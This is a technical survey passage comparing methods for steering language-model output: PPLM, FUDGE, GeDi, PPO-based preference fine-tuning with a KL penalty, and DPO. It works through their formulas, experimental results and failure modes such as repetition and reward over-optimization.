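For topics, nearly all of the improvement in control came from the gradients. For sentiment, reranking alone worked as well as gradients alone and produced much more fluent text. Dathathri and colleagues explain the difference by how often GPT-2 produces the attribute unprompted. Reranking can only choose among passages the model has already written, and GPT-2 writes negative passages fairly often but seldom writes about military affairs.

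The separate results for each sentiment support this. Plain GPT-2's text was judged negative in 34.8% of cases when negative text was wanted, but positive in only 3.7% when positive text was wanted. Reranking did better than gradients on negative text (54.8% to 37.8%) but worse on positive text (28.1% to 41.5%). If only 3.7% of passages are positive, a batch of ten will contain at least one about 31% of the time, so reranking was already close to the most it could achieve. Gradients can exceed that limit because they change what the model writes.

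Reranking was also harder in the topic test because the team kept the best three passages from each batch of ten for topics, but only the best one for sentiment. The explanation omits this difference. At a rate of 11.1%, a batch of ten contains 1.1 passages on the topic on average, so even a perfect ranking would leave no more than 37% of the chosen passages on topic. Reranking for topics would probably have looked somewhat better if the team had kept one passage per batch.

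The clickbait results fit the same pattern. Annotators saw over a third of GPT-2's text as clickbait even without steering. Reranking raised this rate, but gradients alone did not. The drop from 36.3% to 33.3% with gradients alone is about four judgments out of 135, so it doesn't indicate that the gradients weakened control. They did lower fluency, from 3.46 to 2.85. Only gradients and reranking together gave clear control over this style, though four passages in ten still missed it.

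Gradients and reranking work well together because gradients make suitable passages more common and reranking selects them. On sentiment, reranking added 34 percentage points with gradients and 22 without them. Reranking also restored some of the lost fluency, presumably in part because it discarded repetitive passages.

On sentiment, the gradients made the text less fluent, but perplexity did not reflect this. The human fluency rating fell from 3.54 for plain GPT-2 to 2.79 with gradients, while perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8.

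PPLM can also steer text away from an attribute by reversing the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with a classifier for toxic comments, using nonsense strings that another team had designed to provoke racist output. The share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results were mixed on ordinary prompts, each the name of an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

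### Satisfying the classifier without changing the text

A classifier learns to classify real sentences, so its scores mean little for activations that no real sentence would produce. Following its gradient can lead to such activations, which score high but produce poor text. Dathathri and colleagues give this risk as the reason for their two restraints, but they report no test of PPLM without them.

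In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) tested unrestrained optimization on a different kind of system. Their models compress a restaurant review into a short list of numbers, called a code, which guides a language model. Small classifiers predict four attributes from the code, such as sentiment and type of cuisine. To request a combination of attributes, they started from a rough code and adjusted it over 50 steps until the classifiers predicted that combination.

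The classifiers predicted that the optimized codes would produce reviews with the requested attributes, but the generated text often lacked them. Across four language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the reviews had the requested attributes 41.5% to 46.9% of the time, compared with about 42.5% for guessing. Much of the output was repetitive or unrelated to restaurants. The optimized codes were three to seven times farther from the codes of real reviews than codes that worked.

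A penalty on this distance partly fixed the problem, raising accuracy to 57.4% on GPT-2 and 52.8% on a version of Llama and reducing perplexity from about 130 to about 20. Replacing the optimization with a small network that predicted the average code for the requested labels worked better, reaching 67.7% and 81.7% accuracy on the same models.

PPLM has an advantage over these systems because it can check fluency at every step by comparing its next-token probabilities with GPT-2's, which a control code doesn't allow. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often PPLM's text scores well on its classifier without having the intended attribute, but it does show that a high classifier score is poor evidence of control when the text was optimized for that score. PPLM's own results are more reliable because people judged the text, and sentiment was also scored with a second classifier trained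 on other reviews.

### Repetition at high strength

PPLM's most visible failure is repetition. Dathathri and colleagues steered text beginning "The potato" toward science at a range of strengths (α). At α = 0.001 the passage was an ordinary description of a plant. At 0.01 it mentioned researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it was about electrons and chemical bonds. At 0.05, after one sentence, it broke down into "experiment experiment experiment", and at 0.1 it did so almost at once.

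This happens because the word-list score depends only on the chance that the next token is on the list, so a tenth "experiment" counts for as much as the first. GPT-2 also tends to keep repeating a word once it has repeated it, so the restraints, which tie the text to GPT-2's own probabilities, do less and less to prevent further repetition.

Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens largely solved the problem in the examples. By then the passage is about science, and GPT-2 will usually stay on the subject without further updates. With this change, a potato text that had ended up repeating "experiment" at α = 0.03 went on to describe, in full sentences, how the brain responds to food.

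How much steering a passage can tolerate also depends on its opening. When the topic was far from the opening, as when a passage about chickens was steered toward military affairs, the team had to double or triple α. Some of the results were sensible, including one about a chicken-shaped robot that becomes a weapon. Others nearly collapsed into repetition, such as a passage steered toward space in which a pizza restaurant offered "space for an outdoor space space".

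### Control at the wrong moment

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, trace much of the damage to where in a sentence the steering acts. PPLM pushes toward the attribute at every token, even where the attribute doesn't fit.

The main example in the PPLM paper is a passage about potatoes, steered strongly toward military affairs. After the words "it was also one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely continuations were words such as "vegetables" and "crops". PPLM's updates made "war" the most likely, so the sentence called the potato one of the first "war weapons", and the passage soon degenerated into "it was war war for war".

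Steering sentiment can go wrong in the same way. PPLM, given a positive target, continued the opening "My dog died" with "when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" The cheerful continuation makes the whole sentence grotesque.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, CAT-PAW, varies the steering strength from token to token. Its simpler form adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to words associated with the attribute, divides the total by a fixed threshold, and multiplies the steering strength by the result. The strength halves if the total is half the threshold and doubles if it is twice the threshold. With CAT-PAW, the same passage about the potato described it as one of the first "major crops" and mentioned the navy only after reaching the word "British".

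Over a range of control strengths, adding CAT-PAW to PPLM cut average perplexity from 40.7 to 28.3 and left the text about as positive (47.2%, compared with 47.6% for PPLM alone, according to a classifier). Human ratings of fluency at the best setting rose from 2.73 to 3.03. Gu and colleagues note that the method struggles with attributes, such as clickbait, that no list of words can sum up.

### Topics and forms that resist control

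Control also varied widely between topics. With gradients and reranking together, annotators judged 69.4% of politics passages to be on topic, but only 27.2% of military passages. Part of this gap already existed in plain GPT-2, which wrote about politics in 20% of cases and military affairs in 4.4%. But the starting rate doesn't explain all of the variation, because religion started at 5.2%, close to military affairs, and rose to 54.2%.

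Ambiguous words are another likely cause. The military list includes "win", "tank" and "company", which Gu and colleagues point out often appear in text unrelated to war. A program that raises the probability of these words may produce a passage about a business and still get a high score. The religion list has vague entries too, but most of its words that GPT-2 would plausibly use, such as "church" and "Jesus", are less ambiguous.

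PPLM may be unable to steer text toward some attributes because its small classifiers can't recognize them well enough. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) gave several systems the first line of each closing couplet in Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to rhyme, keep the meter and end a sentence. Neither PPLM nor plain GPT-2 produced a single correct couplet. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's classifiers were very poor at recognizing meter and rhyme. They suggest that GPT-2's last layer, which those classifiers take as input, does not hold this information in a form that is easy to extract.

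### From gradients to reweighted probabilities

Later methods kept PPLM's division between a frozen language model and a separate attribute model, but did not use gradients. They multiply the probability of each candidate token by an estimate of how likely the text is to have the attribute if that token comes next, and leave the activations unchanged.

Dathathri and colleagues had tried this form of weighted decoding with their sentiment classifier. Only 18.9% of the passages had the intended sentiment, against 61.1% for PPLM in the same comparison. The classifier may have been the cause. It was trained on whole sentences and averaged over all the tokens, so one more word would barely change its estimate.

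Yang and Klein's FUDGE uses almost the same formula but trains the classifier differently. They took every prefix of each training text and gave it the label of the complete text. The classifier thus learns to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. During generation, FUDGE applies the classifier to the 200 most likely next tokens.

This allows for words that are useful only because of what can follow them. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" could have come after seven syllables, but FUDGE generated "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. PPLM scores only the next token, so it doesn't reward such preparation. FUDGE completed 44% of the couplets correctly.

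In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), including Keskar and McCann from the CTRL team, instead used a model with control codes as the classifier. They trained a small language model with one code for the wanted attribute and another for its opposite. At each step, GeDi runs the small model once under each code and compares the probabilities. For example, if the text so far is equally likely to be positive or negative, and "wonderful" has a probability of 0.02 under the positive code and 0.005 under the negative one, choosing it would make the text 80% likely to be positive. The two runs give this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate.

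The comparison also removes much of the unwanted material that comes with a control code. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the word's estimate is near 50% and it gets no boost. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from such a model, it tended to continue every opening as a film review. When they used the model only to guide GPT-2, the sentiment carried over to other subjects, including the openings of book chapters.

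GeDi raises its estimate to a power greater than 1 to strengthen the control. Gu and colleagues found that text from both GeDi and FUDGE becomes less fluent as the strength increases, as it does with PPLM. Reweighting cuts most of the running time by removing the backward passes, but strong control at an unsuitable point in a sentence still makes the text less fluent.

Researchers continue to use both approaches. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) applies FUDGE to news headlines with two classifiers, one steering toward engaging features and the other away from clickbait. The clickbait classifier learns from unfinished text, as FUDGE's original classifiers did. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses gradients. Its method, K-Steering, trains a classifier on a model's activations and follows the classifier's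 gradient toward wanted labels and away from unwanted ones. K-Steering applies the change at every position in the text, whereas PPLM with a word list adjusts only the last five tokens.

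## Preference fine-tuning with a reward learned from comparisons

In preference fine-tuning, a reward model scores whole continuations, whereas PPLM's classifier scores a text one token ahead, often before the sentence's meaning is clear. Training then identifies which tokens led to a good score. Ziegler and colleagues applied this method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The user samples from the fine-tuned model as usual, without a control code or a separate classifier.

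The method uses three networks that start from the same weights. The base model ρ stays fixed. The reward model r takes an opening x and a continuation y and returns a single number. The policy π generates continuations during training and is the model the user ends up with. For the style experiments, the team first trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, so the base model already generated fiction.

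### Choosing the best of four

The base model wrote four continuations of an excerpt from a book, and a labeler picked the best one. For sentiment, labelers were to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation and treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. For descriptiveness, they were to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. They also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had labeled.

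Offering four continuations makes better use of the labeler's time than offering two, because the labeler has to read the excerpt either way. Each choice also shows that the labeler prefers one continuation to the other three, so 5,000 choices give 15,000 pairwise comparisons.

In an earlier version of the experiment, labelers rated text from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the policy's text changed. A choice between continuations doesn't depend on how a labeler uses a scale.

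### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a copy of the base model with a new last layer, which turns the final activations into one score. That layer starts with random weights. For each comparison, training minimizes

loss(r) = −log( exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) )

where y_b is the continuation the labeler picked and the sum runs over all four. The fraction has the same form as the formula that turns token scores into probabilities. Here it gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice.

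Suppose the four continuations score 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the labeler picked the first. The exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, so the first has a probability of 2.72/5.09, or 0.53. The loss is −ln 0.53, or 0.63. A model that scored all four equally would have a loss of 1.39. Raising the first score to 2 would reduce the loss to 0.28.

The paper prints this loss without the minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would lower the chosen continuation's score, so the working program must include the sign.

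Adding 5 to all four scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Ziegler and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the scores so that the base model's continuations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A continuation with a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the base model's average. The scale matters later, when the program weighs the score against the KL penalty.

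The team also tried to combine the reward model and the policy in a single network, hoping this would make the reward model harder to exploit. This failed because the policy trains on 2 million continuations and the reward model on at most 60,000 human choices. To stay good at both tasks, the network had to train on the same human choices repeatedly, and it overfitted them.

### Training the policy with PPO

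Ziegler and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The policy generates text, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. PPLM instead averages the candidate tokens so that a gradient can pass through them.

They train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round of the style experiments, the policy writes 1,024 continuations. The value function, an extra output on the policy network, predicts the reward. The advantage A estimates how much better or worse the result was than that prediction. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

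A batch of samples is a noisy guide, and one large step in the wrong direction could ruin the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, removes the incentive for large steps by maximizing

min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here q is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the text. The clip function replaces any value outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint.

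If ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 when it is negative. The minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If the advantage is negative but the probability has risen to 0.15, then 1.5 · A is lower than the clipped 1.2 · A, so the objective uses the unclipped value and training still pushes the probability back down.

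*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. An older algorithm, TRPO, enforces that limit with calculations that require more compute.

After four passes over a batch, the program discards it and the policy generates a new one. A full run of 2 million continuations uses nearly 2,000 batches.

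### The KL penalty in use

Clipping restrains each round, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. The reward that PPO maximizes therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The second term, averaged over the policy's own continuations, equals β times the KL divergence. Consider a continuation with a score of 2 when β = 0.15. If it is 20 times more likely under the policy than under the base model, the penalty is 0.15 · ln 20, or 0.45, which leaves a reward of 1.55. If it is a million times more likely, the penalty is 2.07, which exceeds the score.

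The penalty has three purposes. It preserves variety, because a policy that always wrote the same few sentences would be far from the base model. It keeps the policy's text similar to the text on which the reward model was trained. It also defines part of the task, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty has to keep the continuation coherent and relevant to the excerpt.

The program applies the penalty token by token, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains in its account of OpenAI's code. Its example is "usually" followed by ", he would". After one update, the policy has become less likely to write the comma and "he", but 1.9 times more likely to write "would". At β = 0.15, the word "would" incurs a penalty of about 0.10, while the comma and "he" earn small bonuses. The reward model's score, 0.4 in the example, arrives only with the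 last token. The total comes to 0.36. (Hugging Face's text adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward the policy for diverging. The formula in the original paper has the right sign.)

Training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the base model, which made them hard to compare. For the experiments with human labels, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β after each batch:

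e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The sentiment target was 10 nats. If the policy were at 15 nats, the relative error would be 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β would rise by 2%. At that rate, β would double in about 35 rounds. If the policy were at 9 nats, β would fall by 1%.

At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical continuation from the policy is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely under the policy than under the base model. At the descriptiveness target of 6 nats, it is about 400 times more likely.

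The target does not guarantee stable training. Hugging Face reproduced the style experiments with a target of 6 nats for both tasks and found that PyTorch's version of Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, took larger early steps than the TensorFlow version in the original code. In one sentiment run with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the divergence reached 17.5 nats. With an optimizer that imitated TensorFlow's, the reproduction closely matched the original learning curves.

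### Training without the penalty

To show what the penalty prevents, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without it, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy continued three different excerpts with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave the policy's text an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

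They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The words changed, but the output was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly". The bonus rewards variety even when the words don't form sentences, whereas the KL penalty compares the words with what the base model would write.

Like the scores from PPLM's classifier, those from a reward model trained on human choices mean little for text unlike anything the model trained on. The reward model learns from the base model's continuations but then scores those of a policy that is moving away from the base model. If it overrates some unusual kind of text, PPO will make that text more common, and the scores will rise while the writing gets worse.

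Besides the penalty, the team tested a second safeguard, online data collection. In the simpler offline version, labelers see only the base model's continuations, and the reward model is finished before PPO begins. In the online version, labelers keep judging continuations from the current policy, and the reward model is retrained 19 times during the run, so it is trained on the kind of text it has to score.

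### Continuing passages from books

Each excerpt from BookCorpus was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the policy added 24 tokens. Labelers saw only continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24, cut off at that period so that each resembled a complete sentence. In PPO training, a continuation without such a period received a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the base model's average reward.

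The final evaluation used 1,024 excerpts from the BookCorpus test set. The table gives the percentage of excerpts on which a majority of three labelers preferred each model. The first two rows compare policies trained offline.

| Models compared | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 choices against the base model | 88% to 12% | 86% to 14% |
| 5,000 choices against 20,000 choices | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |
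| 5,000 offline against 5,000 online | 50% to 50% | 48% to 52% |

The paper's introduction gives only one figure for stylistic continuation, 86%, whereas OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives both 88% and 86%.

Neither collecting four times as many choices nor collecting them online made much, if any, difference. With 1,024 excerpts, chance typically shifts a percentage by about 1.6 points. Randomness in training adds more uncertainty, which Ziegler and colleagues could not estimate because repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. The small gaps in the last two rows therefore don't show that more choices or online collection helped.

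Ziegler and colleagues suggest that online collection was unnecessary because the style tasks need little data. Earlier research found that pretrained language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few labeled examples. The KL penalty probably helped too, since it kept the policy's output close to the text that labelers had judged offline.

The minimum number of choices needed is less clear. Performance fell with fewer than 5,000, but according to the paper's conclusion, 2,500 were enough for good results on sentiment. The descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 choices did poorly, which the team attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning.

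The 88% and 86% are strong results, but the evaluation used the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the reward model. If those labelers had a peculiar idea of "descriptive", the policy would have learned it and scored well for it. The paper acknowledges this and includes random samples so that readers can judge.

In one sample, three people walk up to the counter of a police station where a constable is studying some papers. The base model continues with plain dialogue, such as "Hello, can I help you?" In the sentiment policy's three versions, the constable turns to them with a smile, stands up and smiles, or smiles and waves them in with twinkling eyes. These continuations are fluent and fit the scene but are very similar. The paper prints nine continuations from each model, and seven of the sentiment policy's mention someone smiling, compared with none of the base model's.

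The descriptiveness policy also repeats certain subjects. Most of its printed samples describe faces, hands or posture. After a character looks behind her to check for pursuers, the base model writes "There were no signs of anyone", while the policy writes "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." The policy's sentence is more vivid, but it names a character who does not appear in the excerpt. Nine samples per task are too few to measure variety, but they suggest that the policies learned a few reliable ways to please the labelers.

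### A simulated labeler

Human preferences have no exact formula, so nobody can calculate how close a policy comes to fully satisfying them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore ran a test in which a program replaced the human labelers. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log-odds that a text was positive as the true reward. The program always chose the continuation with the highest reward.

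The policy was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with a target of 8 nats. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, training produced nearly as much reward as using the classifier's scores directly in PPO. The learned reward model sometimes sped up progress early in training.

The simulation and the human test measured different things, which may explain why these numbers seem to conflict with the finding that 5,000 human choices were enough. The simulation measured how closely the policy approached the maximum score of one classifier. The human test measured only which of two models people preferred, and a policy can win that comparison without learning every detail of their taste. The policies also differed in size by a factor of six.

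Because the reward was known, the team could also estimate the highest possible reward at each level of divergence. After 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, PPO was still well short of that maximum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The policy in the main experiments could therefore probably have gained more style for the same divergence if it had been trained longer.

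### A sign error

In one run, a mistake in the code reversed the reward, so training favored text that the reward model scored as bad. Reversing the whole of R would normally produce incoherent text, because it turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from the base model. But the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, which restored its proper effect. In effect, the policy maximized

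R(x, y) = −r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The policy learned to write the worst text it could while staying close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote only those, even when the excerpt was innocent.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

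This failure would be harder to detect automatically than the gibberish from the run without a penalty. Perplexity would look normal because the text was fluent, and the divergence could look normal too. Someone has to read the output or check it with a separate sentiment judge.

### Direct preference optimization

In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, uses pairs of texts, with the preferred one written y_w and the rejected one y_l, and minimizes

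L = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

The derivation starts from the same goal as before, a high reward with a penalty on KL divergence. The best policy for any given reward has a known formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

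Both texts in a pair continue the same opening, so the last term cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves the reward-model loss for two options, with scores computed from the policy's probabilities. DPO can then adjust the policy directly with ordinary gradients on a fixed set of pairs.

At the start, the policy equals the base model, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 4. With β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, σ gives only 0.53, and the ratio would have to grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, to reach 0.8. A small β therefore lets the policy move much farther from the base model, as it does in PPO.

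The gradient also gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. In the example with β = 1, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This weighting matters because training can always make a rejected text less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tested a simpler loss that raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting. On a summarizing task, a model trained with this loss produced long strings of "when when when".

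### Direct preference optimization on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO using sentiment in IMDb film reviews. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, the size Ziegler and colleagues had used, on such reviews. The model then wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of 2 to 8 tokens. With no human raters in the experiment, a sentiment classifier ranked the four continuations, which gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

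The team trained 22 models, varying the method and how strongly it held the model to the base model. The PPO runs targeted divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats from the base model, and the DPO runs used values of β from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 training steps, the team measured the average reward according to the classifier and the divergence from the base model, then plotted one against the other.

DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores in place of a learned reward model, so an inaccurate reward model cannot fully explain PPO's disadvantage. Both methods have the same objective, so at least part of the difference must come from how well each optimizes it. This fits the earlier simulation, in which PPO fell short of the best possible reward until it had trained for much longer. The paper shows the result only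 as a plot.

The experiment is better evidence of how well the methods optimize a reward than of how well they control text as readers would judge it, because the same classifier labeled the training pairs and scored the results, and nobody rated the reviews for sentiment or fluency. DPO was also tested on summarization, with both methods trained on people's comparisons of summaries. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

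Other researchers have reused the film-review test to compare training losses. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds control over the divergence at each token. With GPT-2 Large and the same classifier, its two variants achieved higher reward than DPO at low divergence. Raising α, an extra setting in the second variant, controls the divergence more tightly but makes training slower and harder. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the test to a set of new losses, using continuations of up to 60 tokens and averaging the results over ten generations.

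### A code and a reward in one model

Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy writes only positive text, so a user who wants negative text needs a second policy. Żal, Lu and Gu (2024) avoided this in *Sentiment- and Keyword-Controllable Text Generation in German with Pre-trained Language Models* by combining a control code with a reward. They fine-tuned a German GPT-2 on reviews that each began with a "positive" or "negative" tag, then trained it further with PPO. The reward was a classifier's score for the sentiment named in the tag.

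The evaluation used 100 texts, half with each tag, and the model continued each one from the first ten words of a real review. According to the classifier, the untuned model produced the requested sentiment in 68% of cases, probably because the opening of a review often reveals its verdict. Fine-tuning on tagged reviews raised this to 84–87%, and PPO raised it to 99–100%.

A second test began every text with a neutral sentence about a hotel stay and pushed the model to include three neutral nouns. The untuned model's accuracy fell to 40–42%, while the models trained with PPO stayed at 96–100%. The tag therefore had a strong effect even when the opening didn't indicate the sentiment.

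The near-perfect scores warrant caution because the same classifier supplied the reward and judged the results. Żal and colleagues justify this by treating the generated texts as new data, but PPO had trained the model to score well with that classifier. The automatic fluency check, perplexity, is also weak. It was about 1.1 before and after PPO, which would mean that the scoring model was almost certain of every token, and such a low value leaves little room to distinguish good text from bad.

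## The target distribution the three methods share

In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues listed the three methods as three kinds of model. CTRL was a conditional model, p(x|a), PPLM was a product, p(x)p(a|x), and the fine-tuned GPT-2 was p(x), with no attribute in its formula. Mathematically, though, all three target the same distribution under the right conditions. Their outputs differ because those conditions rarely hold and because each method approximates that distribution differently.

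### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule splits the distribution the user wants into two factors:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The first factor is the base model and the second is the attribute model. The divisor p(a) is the share of the base model's text that has the attribute. It is the same for every x, so it only makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the base model can continue an opening in only three ways, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a classifier gives them a 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 chance of being positive. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each product by that sum gives target probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The second continuation has a higher target probability than the third, even though its classifier score is lower, because it is three times as likely under the base model.

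Rejection sampling can draw from this target without gradients or training. A program would generate continuations from the base model and keep each one with a probability equal to its classifier score. Of 100 continuations, about 60, 30 and 10 would be of each kind, and the program would keep 6, 15 and 9 of them, which matches the target's proportions. It would discard the other 70, and far more if the attribute were rare. Annotators rated 3.7% of unsteered GPT-2 passages positive, and at that rate the program would discard about 26 passages for each one it kept.

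Even exact sampling from the target would produce some text that is not positive. The average classifier score in the example rises from 0.30 to only 0.54, because the continuations most likely under the base model keep some of their probability.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given opening x, the penalized reward that preference fine-tuning maximizes, averaged over the policy's continuations, is

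J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ]

Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that maximizes it:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) follows the same route. Solving the formula for the reward, as DPO does, gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β · log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels ρ and leaves

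J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as moving the policy toward π\*.

If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score, r = log p(a|y), and β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and the formula becomes ρ(y|x) · p(a|y) / Z, which is Bayes' rule with Z as p(a). For other values of β, the classifier's score is raised to the power 1/β. The table applies this to the three continuations.

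| | First | Second | Third | KL from base (nats) | Average classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.25 | 0.90 |

Only the row for β = 1 is p(x|a). Smaller values of β shift the distribution toward text with higher classifier confidence, and at β = 0.1 almost all the probability is on the single highest-scoring continuation. GeDi does much the same at each token when it raises its estimate to a power greater than 1.

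### Rewards that are not log-probabilities

The match with Bayes' rule depends on the reward, and none of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments used the logarithm of a classifier's probability as the reward. In their test with a simulated labeler, the true reward was the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With log-odds and β = 1, the target for the three continuations is 0.05, 0.24 and 0.71, so the third gets more than twice its share under Bayes' rule. Log-odds also have no upper limit. When a classifier's score rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-probability barely changes but the log-odds rise by 2.3, so training still rewards the policy for making a plainly positive text more extreme.

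A reward learned from human choices could be a log-probability in one special case. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out that log φ(y) is the right reward for a person who picks each of several texts with a probability proportional to its score φ(y). Such a person would choose the third continuation 60% of the time, since 0.9/(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.6. A person who reliably picks the most positive text, as the simulated labeler did, would choose it every time, and the reward model would learn much larger gaps between rewards.

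Rescaling the learned reward or adjusting β during training changes the exponent on the score, so a given β does not correspond to a fixed strength of an attribute.

The divergence itself is easier to interpret. Conditioning on an attribute never takes the model further from its starting point than −ln p(a), because

KL( p(x|a), p(x) ) = Σ p(x|a) · ln( p(a|x) / p(a) )

and p(a|x) is at most 1. For an attribute found in 3.7% of texts, the limit is 3.3 nats. The sentiment policy had a target of 10 nats, enough to condition on something that occurs once in 22,000 texts. The 3.7% comes from a different GPT-2 with other openings and longer passages, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that the policy was aiming well past "positive" toward the most positive text available, which is also what the labelers had instructions to pick.

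### How each method misses the target

PPLM builds its text one token at a time, and for that purpose Bayes' rule becomes

p(xₜ₊₁ | x≤ₜ, a) ∝ p(xₜ₊₁ | x≤ₜ) · p(a | x≤ₜ₊₁)

The last factor is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute, averaged over all the ways the base model might finish it. For example, if the base model would complete "The film was not" favorably 60% of the time, with "dull" or a similar word, then "not" should score 0.6 for positive sentiment, even though the fragment sounds negative. FUDGE's classifier estimates this chance. PPLM's classifier scores the fragment as it stands, one token ahead, and its word lists are even further from p(a|x).

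PPLM's sampling is also approximate. Dathathri and colleagues describe it as inspired by a Langevin sampler, an algorithm that follows a gradient and adds random noise at every step. The exact form of the algorithm also accepts or rejects each step, so that its samples eventually follow the intended distribution. PPLM takes only a few steps per token and omits both the noise and the accept-or-reject test, so its passages are not guaranteed to follow p(x|a), even if the classifier is perfect.

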